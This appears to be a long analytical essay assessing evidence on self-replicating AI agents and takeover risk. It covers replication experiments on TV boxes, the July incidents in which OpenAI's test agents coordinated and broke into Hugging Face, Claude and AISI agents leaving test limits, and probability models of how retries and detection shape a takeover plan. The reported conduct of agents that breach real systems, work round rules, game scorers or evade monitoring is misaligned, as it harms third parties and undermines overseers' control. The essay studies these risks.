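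According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the worm found about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and then copied itself in 88% of cases, so a complete attack succeeded about 37% of the time. The researchers supplied helper tools for the copying, which raised the 88% figure. A single attack would usually fail, but the worm had a week and could keep trying.

Guan and colleagues used a deliberately vulnerable network and did not try to make the worm hard to detect. Defenders could still stop it by patching machines, cancelling stolen passwords or cutting parts of the network off from each other. As in Palisade's test, nobody did any of this during the experiment.

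### Fifteen television boxes

Poorly secured household devices have much less memory than company servers, but there are far more of them, and their owners seldom check them. On 12 October 2026, a month after Amodei warned of a botnet across the whole internet, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from spreading across these household devices.

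One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across the boxes, because no single box could hold the model in its 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. One successful run in Pan and colleagues' study took 32 rounds of thinking. If each round required 300 tokens, the boxes would need almost seven hours to write them, not counting time spent reading or copying files. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that parts of the replication process could take days on weak hardware.

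Another experiment tested whether a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from hobbyists' boards to data-centre processors. This ability gives an AI worm an advantage over an ordinary worm, which needs a person to prepare a version for each new kind of device.

The researchers also let copies of this small model leave notes for later copies. The success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes. This modestly supports Segerie's fear that replicating agents would get better at surviving, and the improvement didn't require the slow natural selection that Ngo dismissed.

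The main replication test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An agent started on one of them and had to find the others, transfer files and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They could ask a larger model for help but did not do so usefully.

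Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains why this was not self-replication in the usual sense. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on the devices. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 372 gigabytes, which is the entire memory of 93 TV boxes.

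The test also let anyone access the devices without a password. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, complained that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the open access makes their results an upper bound, and that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

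Kurtzer's complaint about the missing passwords is fair, but getting into badly secured devices is probably not the hardest part. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet with no AI, to take over large numbers of routers and cameras and knock major websites offline. The separate server is a more serious problem for Anthropic's conclusion. The only model that could finish the job did not fit on the devices, though some of the others came closer to fitting.

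### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after". Several news reports shortened this forecast. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, for example, says small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is weaker, because passing a test with open devices and an outside server is only one step towards replicating in the real world.

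By the end of October, the forecast had not come true. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, said he expected to see self-replicating models but that they were "in the future". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, said he would have guessed that the time to be really worried was the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic probably had information he lacked.

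Small models have been catching up quickly. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test, although GPT-5.4 was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. But GLM-5.2 is hard to match. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, considers its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 81% in Palisade's test. A model that matched GLM-5.2 only at setting up other models on open devices might still be much worse at breaking into closed ones.

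The agent would also have to run its model on captured hardware. At half a byte per parameter, even a model with 9 billion parameters needs 4.5 gigabytes of memory, which is more than one of the TV boxes has. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and would have to run slowly across several boxes. Anthropic's forecast covers what small models will be able to do, not how fast they would run on these devices. Making them faster would require better software or better household devices.

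Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and that the post was an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after three months of revelations about rogue AI, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

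Martin is right about what Anthropic demonstrated in October, but Ji's answer fits the forecast better. A company that sells AI might gain from making AI sound powerful, and Engadget notes that Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought worry about reckless competitors was a more likely motive. Neither motive affects the most important result for the forecast, that small models could already do many of the steps separately.

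Bailey doubts that a real AI botnet would copy a whole model onto every device. He expects it to install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, as some existing malware does. This would largely solve the memory problem, because only a few machines would need to run the model. But defenders who found those machines could do much more damage by shutting them down than by shutting down the others.

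### Keeping the copies running

Every experiment so far has ended as soon as the copy was working, or within a week after that. No experiment included a team that noticed the copies and tried to remove them. The best evidence about how well copies survive such efforts comes from earlier botnets.

During the Mirai clean-up, internet providers could notify customers whose devices were infected and limit their connections until they fixed the problem. According to Anthropic figures reported in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, this method cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified.

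Suppose that the infected population would double every d days if nobody removed any copies, and that clean-up would halve it every h days if no new copies appeared. Starting from N₀ infected devices, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d − t/h)

The population grows if d is smaller than h and shrinks if d is larger. If providers remove infections at a constant rate, h is about 3.8 days when they clear 92% in 14 days and about 7.2 days when they clear 74%. Anthropic expects a small replicator to double every few days but doesn't give an exact number. The table shows how much it would matter whether d is three days or five.

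| Doubling time without clean-up | If clean-up removes 74% in 14 days | If clean-up removes 92% in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Doubles every 5 days | Doubles every 14 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 16 days | Halves every 17 days |

A clean-up like one internet providers have already achieved would eliminate the replicator at five days, but at three days it would only slow the spread until vulnerable devices became scarce. Both results assume that every provider takes part, that cleaned devices stay clean, and that an AI worm is no harder to remove than Mirai was. An agent that could find new ways into cleaned devices would make all three assumptions less likely to hold. But providers can respond faster to a threat they expect, and an infection that takes days to spread gives them time to act.

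Dividing a model across devices adds another weakness. If each of the 15 TV boxes holds a piece that no other box has, the model stops when any one of them drops out. Under the better clean-up, a single box has an even chance of lasting 3.8 days, but the whole set has an even chance of lasting only about six hours, less than the almost seven hours it would need to write the 32 rounds of thinking. Boxes would also drop out when people unplugged their televisions. Spare boxes would help, but the worm would have to capture them first and keep replacing the ones it lost.

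This makes small replicators a poor basis for a takeover in the near future, even if no one can eradicate them. They might still be a lasting nuisance and perhaps an early warning. Zhou and Freeman expect slow replicators to appear before faster ones that could break into better-defended machines or steal the keys people use to pay for AI services.

Data centres avoid most of these problems, because their hardware is fast enough to run a strong model and an agent would not have to keep 15 unreliable machines working together. But companies own and monitor that hardware and can switch it off, and the argument that larger operations are easier to detect fully applies to an agent that needs dozens of expensive processors. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through a commercial data centre. In the longer run, the agent would also depend on people to make new chips and keep the power on.

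Renting computing power would be safer for an agent than stealing it, because a paying customer doesn't look like an intruder. But the agent would need a steady income and an identity that the cloud company accepted. The models tested in RepliBench could already navigate the rental websites but could not pass the identity check. A person willing to show their own passport could get the agent past that check.

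## What agents did in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents broke into real organisations without being asked to. Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, but they are better evidence of what agents do when stuck or short of resources than the replication tests are, because in most of those tests people told the agents to spread.

### Stuck on an impossible test

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed a series of runs on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to have no contact with one another or with the internet. It turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

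Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not lead to the flag. In its report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so the agents that looked for help were mostly stuck.

One of these agents worked for hours before concluding that its task couldn't be done. It had noticed that other agents were installing software from the same internal server, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. A sceptic might have expected the agents to repeat themselves until their budgets ran out instead.

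OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' records. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, had argued in the Alignment Forum discussion that rogue agents would be hard to eliminate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

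The museum's job stopped when its credit ran out, but the board let a project continue after individual agents had stopped. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, which took over the research and later directed hundreds of agents. Some agents became recruiters, who looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing.

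On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

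About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

Only a few agents made the important discoveries, but hundreds of others learned of them within hours and changed what they were working on. Karnofsky and *AI 2027* describe this as an advantage of having large numbers of copies.

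### An error that hundreds of agents shared

The attack was also a waste of effort. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit flags made this way because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so any of them could have submitted the flag and passed.

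Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test they already had the means to pass.

The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner made the same kind of mistake, acting for a long time on a belief it had never tested. The July agents' mistake was more understandable, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and couldn't tell the others whether the answer had worked. Some agents found a way to get information about the scorer to the board after their runs had ended, but the first such messages showed little more than that something had read the flag. Adding hundreds of agents did not correct the error, probably because nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper.

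The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. Their coordination also broke down at times. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A second accidentally impersonated one of the others and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Several crashed their own machines during experiments. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, but they think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long time.

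### Nine days to find the source

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One of them misread the resulting error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

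This part of the incident supports the argument from resources. The agents had administrator-level access to another company's machines, but they were still running on computers that OpenAI controlled. When their runs ended, they could no longer direct the attack.

OpenAI hadn't stopped the agents deliberately, because it didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at the test. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, they found evidence that their own agents were behind it.

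Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, the agents used the shared server so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board whose importance the people leading the response had not understood.

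Within two days, agents from new runs had a new board. The agent that founded it didn't know that others had started a separate board five hours earlier. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes this as agents rebuilding their network, which overstates the continuity. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for contacting one another through improvised channels, and thinks this made them more likely to think of doing so. If so, replacing the server could not have solved the problem, because the tendency was in the model's weights.

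On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared server. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it acted fairly quickly. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving this family of research models, although six days later it found and shut down one more version. These agents were trying to pass a test, so their shutdown is poor evidence about how hard it would be to stop agents that had prepared for a shutdown.

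### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and broke into an organisation's real systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

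The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but someone had misconfigured them, so an agent might reasonably have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased prototype, and the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

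A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through two hacking challenges, for a total of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get code accepted into a real software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI called the attempt its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes AISI's conclusion that the agents' attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

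Agents overstepped in about one in 12 runs at AISI and one in 23,500 at Anthropic. Most of this gap probably comes from how the two organisations tested and counted. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic's figure covers runs connected with successful break-ins. AISI admitted that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

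Agents can behave this way outside security tests too. Axios reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a sold-out fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. It should have asked the gym for a place, though that might not have worked.

### An account with no credit

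Earlier in the year, METR had examined whether agents inside AI companies could do something similar on a larger scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company had prioritized shutting it down.

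One case from the assessment closely resembles the museum's final problem. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account whose password it had received. The account had run out of credit. The agent noted that its instructions required GPT-3.5, but that the scorer would check only the results. It searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

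Opus 4.6 found a substitute without help, which counts against the idea that an empty account will always stop an agent. But it only had to replace one of its tools, while somebody else kept paying for the computing power it ran on. An escaped agent would have the harder task of securing that computing power itself. METR also cites a test in which Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in all four runs.

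METR's doubts about robustness come mainly from the agents' poor judgment. The agents could complete engineering projects that would take a person days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile AI. He wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a hostile model might take small early steps unnoticed, but that Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks.

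METR also had a fairly modest motive in mind, which was that extra computing power could help agents finish very hard tasks or appear to finish them. Agents given such tasks often cheated. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its assessment. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. They could also have details removed, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on the main question. Rein's exercise took place at only one of the four companies.

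The assessment also covered only mid-February to mid-March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The July attack came four months after the assessment ended and was much larger than a small deployment. OpenAI had launched the agents itself but didn't know that about 700 of them were attacking another company. Even so, the attack doesn't refute METR's conclusion about hiding. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents that tampered with their own records were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They discussed their plans on a message board that OpenAI's staff could have read. The attack is strong evidence that a company can overlook hundreds of agents, but much weaker evidence that agents could hide from a company looking for them.

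### Negligence or persistence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the attack a major warning shot, and that it might be the last one people get. Those who share her alarm see more persistence and coordination in the attack than sceptics had expected. Amodei based his warning about a botnet on the same incident.

Vishal Misra, by contrast, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the attack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue.

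OpenAI's findings support much of this. It had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found the original, copied it and received a reward. Over one of the training runs that led to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. Weak security explains how they could use a shared server to communicate, and why nobody stopped them in June.

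The negligence reading also explains why the set-up made so much difference. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, using ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could cut agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the result fits the view that the agents were not set on attacking anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

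But poor security at OpenAI explains only how the agents got out. To get into Hugging Face, they had to find and exploit weaknesses in another company's working systems. The exposed logins helped them, as they would have helped a human criminal, but the agents still had to do most of the work. Poor security also doesn't explain why agents handed projects to one another or risked their own results for the group.

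Misra's phrase "trained to do" also needs qualifying. The agents did what their training had rewarded, but their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it. OpenAI didn't intend to teach them to get around rules. If training for persistence can have this effect by accident, other developers may get the same result, because customers want agents that don't give up. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

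Other facts are hard to reconcile with Cotra's reading. Persistence doesn't explain why hundreds of capable agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist, or why one of them waited for a service that had locked it out. The investigators' report may also make the agents look more impressive than they were. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the agents doing the reading often sided with the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated.

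The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Misra and Guerrero-Saade mainly explain who was at fault, and their case on that question is strong. A developer can train an agent to be persistent and then carelessly let it escape. Whoever was to blame, many agents that could not complete their tasks spent days looking for other ways forward, which someone would not predict from watching an agent re-enter an expired password.

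### The incidents that nobody reports

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents get past obstacles. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Agents that gave up at an obstacle would not have prompted a 91-page investigation, so the sample leaves out those failures. The study of 95 failed runs has the opposite flaw, because it left out successes.

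Most of the known cases also come from hacking tests, where developers remove safeguards and give agents tasks that involve breaking into systems. Agents doing office work have fewer reasons to attack a server, and they usually run with more restrictions.

The sample also leaves out some incidents that would make agents look more dangerous. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations Claude broke into hadn't noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it searched old records. Developers that haven't searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing it, and a search is least likely to find the agents that hide best.

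OpenAI also influenced what outsiders could learn by choosing the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Those dates excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. To show how often agents get stuck, the logs would also have to include runs in which an agent met the same obstacle and stopped.

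## How reliable a takeover attempt would have to be

Whether a takeover could succeed depends on the consequences of each failure, so even complete logs of where agents stop would not settle the question. Some failures would delay an agent by only a few hours, while one that brings the police may end the attempt. LeCun's formula treats every failure as fatal, while the reply that agents can recover treats most failures as short delays. A small calculation covers both cases.

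Suppose a takeover plan has n stages, such as raising money or copying weights, and the agents must pass all of them. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p. After each failed attempt, there is a probability d that somebody works out what is going on and ends the plan. Otherwise the agents try again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

Let S be the chance that they eventually pass a stage. They pass at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) they fail unnoticed and are back where they started, so

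S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

and the chance of completing the whole plan is Sⁿ. The table shows the results for ten stages.

| Success rate per attempt | Every failure ends the plan | One failure in ten does | One failure in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 39% | 91% |
| 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.002% | 18% |

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows how many stages a takeover would have, and real stages would differ from one another.

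In the middle row, the agents fail half the time in every column, but their chance of completing the plan rises from one in a thousand to nine in ten as a smaller share of failures ends the plan. Agents that succeed half the time fail once per stage on average, while agents that succeed 5% of the time fail 19 times, and every failure gives somebody another chance to notice. For an even chance of completing ten stages, at most about 7% of the first group's failures can end the plan, compared with about 0.4% of the second group's.

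Unreliable agents can therefore still succeed if they can retry enough times without being noticed. But if p is zero at any stage, the plan fails however well the agents hide. Even if an agent fails nine times out of ten, it might still succeed at a takeover, but we can't conclude that it would succeed just because it can keep trying, since p might be zero at some stage.

### Limits on trying again

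Unlimited retries are the most generous assumption in the calculation. Passing ten stages takes an average of 20 attempts if each has a 50% chance of success, and 200 if each has a 5% chance. At one attempt per week, that is about five months or almost four years. The longer the agents take, the more likely it is that somebody shuts them down for an unrelated reason, such as an unpaid bill. If the chance of that is 2% each week, they have a 67% chance of lasting 20 weeks and a 2% chance of lasting 200.

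The agents' chance of success also depends on whether they can choose where to use their attempts. Suppose they have 30 attempts for a ten-stage plan, each attempt succeeds half the time, and one failure in a hundred ends the plan. If they can use the attempts at any stage, their chance of completing the plan is 89%, barely less than with unlimited attempts. If they get only three attempts per stage, it falls to 25%, because three failures at any one stage stop them. A website that locks an account after three wrong passwords imposes this kind of per-stage limit.

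With a limited budget, agents also have to decide when to give up on a stage, and repeated failure doesn't reliably show that a stage is impossible. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026), a study of a small coding model, points out that a task the model solves in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. The model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all of its first eight runs. Slightly altered versions of the agent then solved seven of these over eight more runs. Some of the remaining 76 may be impossible for the model, and others may just be unlikely to be solved in so few runs.

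The agents in that study rarely ran out of time. In 93% of the failed runs on one machine, they submitted a repair that failed the tests. An agent that fails this way has no indication that it should try again unless its environment provides one.

### Copies with the same blind spot

Agents could get more attempts by running more copies, but copies tend to fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple way to allow for this. With probability ρ, all the copies get the same result, and otherwise their results are independent. If k copies each try a stage once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

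ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose ten copies each have a 50% chance of success at each stage, and nobody interferes. They get through ten stages 99% of the time if ρ is 0, about 6% of the time if ρ is 0.5, and 0.3% of the time if ρ is 0.9. One copy with one attempt per stage gets through all ten 0.1% of the time, so the other nine copies add almost nothing when ρ is 0.9.

Values that high do occur. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39% and 37% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 24% of the missions where at least one did. The actual figure was 90%, a ρ of about 0.9. One agent was handing its work to the other, so some of the first agent's failures probably caused the second to fail. But failures also overlapped strongly when the agents worked separately, even when their models came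 from different companies.

The strongest models show a similar pattern. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks to repair security flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks and some of the time on another 44, so it passed at least about 60% of its attempts. Four independent attempts at that rate would have solved about 97% of the tasks, but Astra solved 73%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent and gained more from retrying, solving 79%. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test built from scientific software, Astra's result changed between attempts on only 8 of 85 tasks, compared with 33 for a Gemini model. Rabanser and colleagues count this consistency as part of reliability, but it also means that a second attempt is less likely to succeed where the first failed.

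A group of agents running on different models would do better. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, against 198 for Opus 5.5 alone. But different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models overlapped more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people. Both studies tested older models on answering questions, so CWE-bench is the better guide to what agents could do. The agents in a mixed group would also have to agree on a goal before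 their differences could help in a takeover.

Overlapping failures can also help the agents. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that they make a set of backups less reliable, because it fails only when every member fails, but make a chain more reliable, because it fails when any link does. A plan with ten independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If an agent can handle either every stage or none, the same 50% per stage gives the plan a 50% chance. Multiplying average success rates could therefore badly underestimate the chance that a particular agent can complete a particular plan.

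### Defenders who learn

So far we have assumed that an unnoticed failure changes nothing. In practice, a bank that sees a strange transfer may tighten its rules without suspecting an AI. Suppose nobody stops the plan, but each failure halves the chance that the next attempt at that stage succeeds, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. Even with unlimited attempts, the agents would pass the stage only 71% of the time, and they would complete ten such stages 3% of the time.

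Agents can learn from failures too. In Anthropic's replication experiments, notes left by earlier copies helped later ones, though nobody was trying to stop them. An attacker also knows what it was trying to do, while a defender may not notice that anything happened. But defenders also learn from attacks by criminals and foreign governments, and a company that fixes a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update.

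### A stage that no agent can pass

The calculation favours sceptics most if there is a necessary stage that the agents cannot complete. An average success rate can hide such a stage. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested agents on physical tasks made up of several stages. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, against 31% in a comparison based on where they failed on other tasks. In the standard version, agents failed 66% of the stages they reached that involved handling materials, such as wiping or pouring, 45% of those that involved walking or balancing, and 20% of those that involved mechanisms.

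But an impossible stage blocks only the plans that include it. An agent that can't pour a liquid can pay someone to do it, and an agent that fails an identity check can get a person with a passport to complete it. To rule out takeover this way, a sceptic has to find a stage that every plan must include, that people won't do for the agents, and that the agents won't soon learn to do. Physical industry is the best candidate, but whether every plan requires agents to run it without people depends on the agents' goals.

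### What would stop each route

An escaped agent's scarcest resource is computing power that it can keep. Many of its failures would do little harm to its plan, because a cloud company that rejects a suspicious application may not tell anyone else. Unlike the other stages, survival requires continuous effort while the agent works on everything else. Losing its machines or its last money is therefore the kind of failure most likely to end the plan, and a slow agent has more time in which this could happen.

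Inside a developer's data centre, an agent's scarce resource is freedom from scrutiny. Failing at ordinary programming would do almost nothing to harm its plan, but a clumsy attempt to switch off the monitoring could end it. The company also keeps records, so a failure that nobody notices at the time can still end the plan months later, as Anthropic's search through old test runs suggests. So d depends on whether people look through the records, as well as on who is watching at the time.

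When people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, users retry failed tasks themselves for as long as they trust the systems. The failures that could stop the handover are public and embarrassing ones, such as a fatal accident that leads a government to take decisions back.

The calculation fits this route worst, because there may be no plan and no attempt to notice, and so no failed attempt to serve as a warning. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux describes how this might happen. People can automate themselves out of a decision, or AI systems can in effect join the group that decides. Boudreaux finds "agenda control" the most subtle possibility, in which people still choose, but from options that AI has shaped. People might even feel relieved to lose control.

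### Failed attempts as warnings

On the other routes, a failed plan might lead people to prevent the next one, as titotal expects. The same formula can represent this. Let q be the chance that an entire plan succeeds, and r the chance that a failed plan provokes a response strong enough to prevent all later ones. If there is always another plan, the chance that one eventually succeeds is

q / (q + (1 − q)r)

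If each plan has a 0.1% chance of success (q), the chance that some plan eventually succeeds is 1% when r is 10%, 9% when r is 1%, and 50% when r is 0.1%. Agents that improve between attempts would raise q and so increase all of these figures. If the first plan has a 39% chance of success, even a perfect response to failure would be too late 39% of the time, because the first plan would already have succeeded.

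A response requires somebody to see the failure, understand it and act on it. If each step has a 50% chance given the one before, r is 12.5%. If each has a 10% chance, r is 0.1%.

Failures are hardest to recognise when it is most important to recognise them. In the first table, agents that succeed at half their attempts and are exposed by one failure in a hundred complete the plan 91% of the time, and in all of those cases nobody had recognised any of their earlier failures. Clumsy agents give many more warnings, but they do less damage, so their warnings are easier to dismiss.

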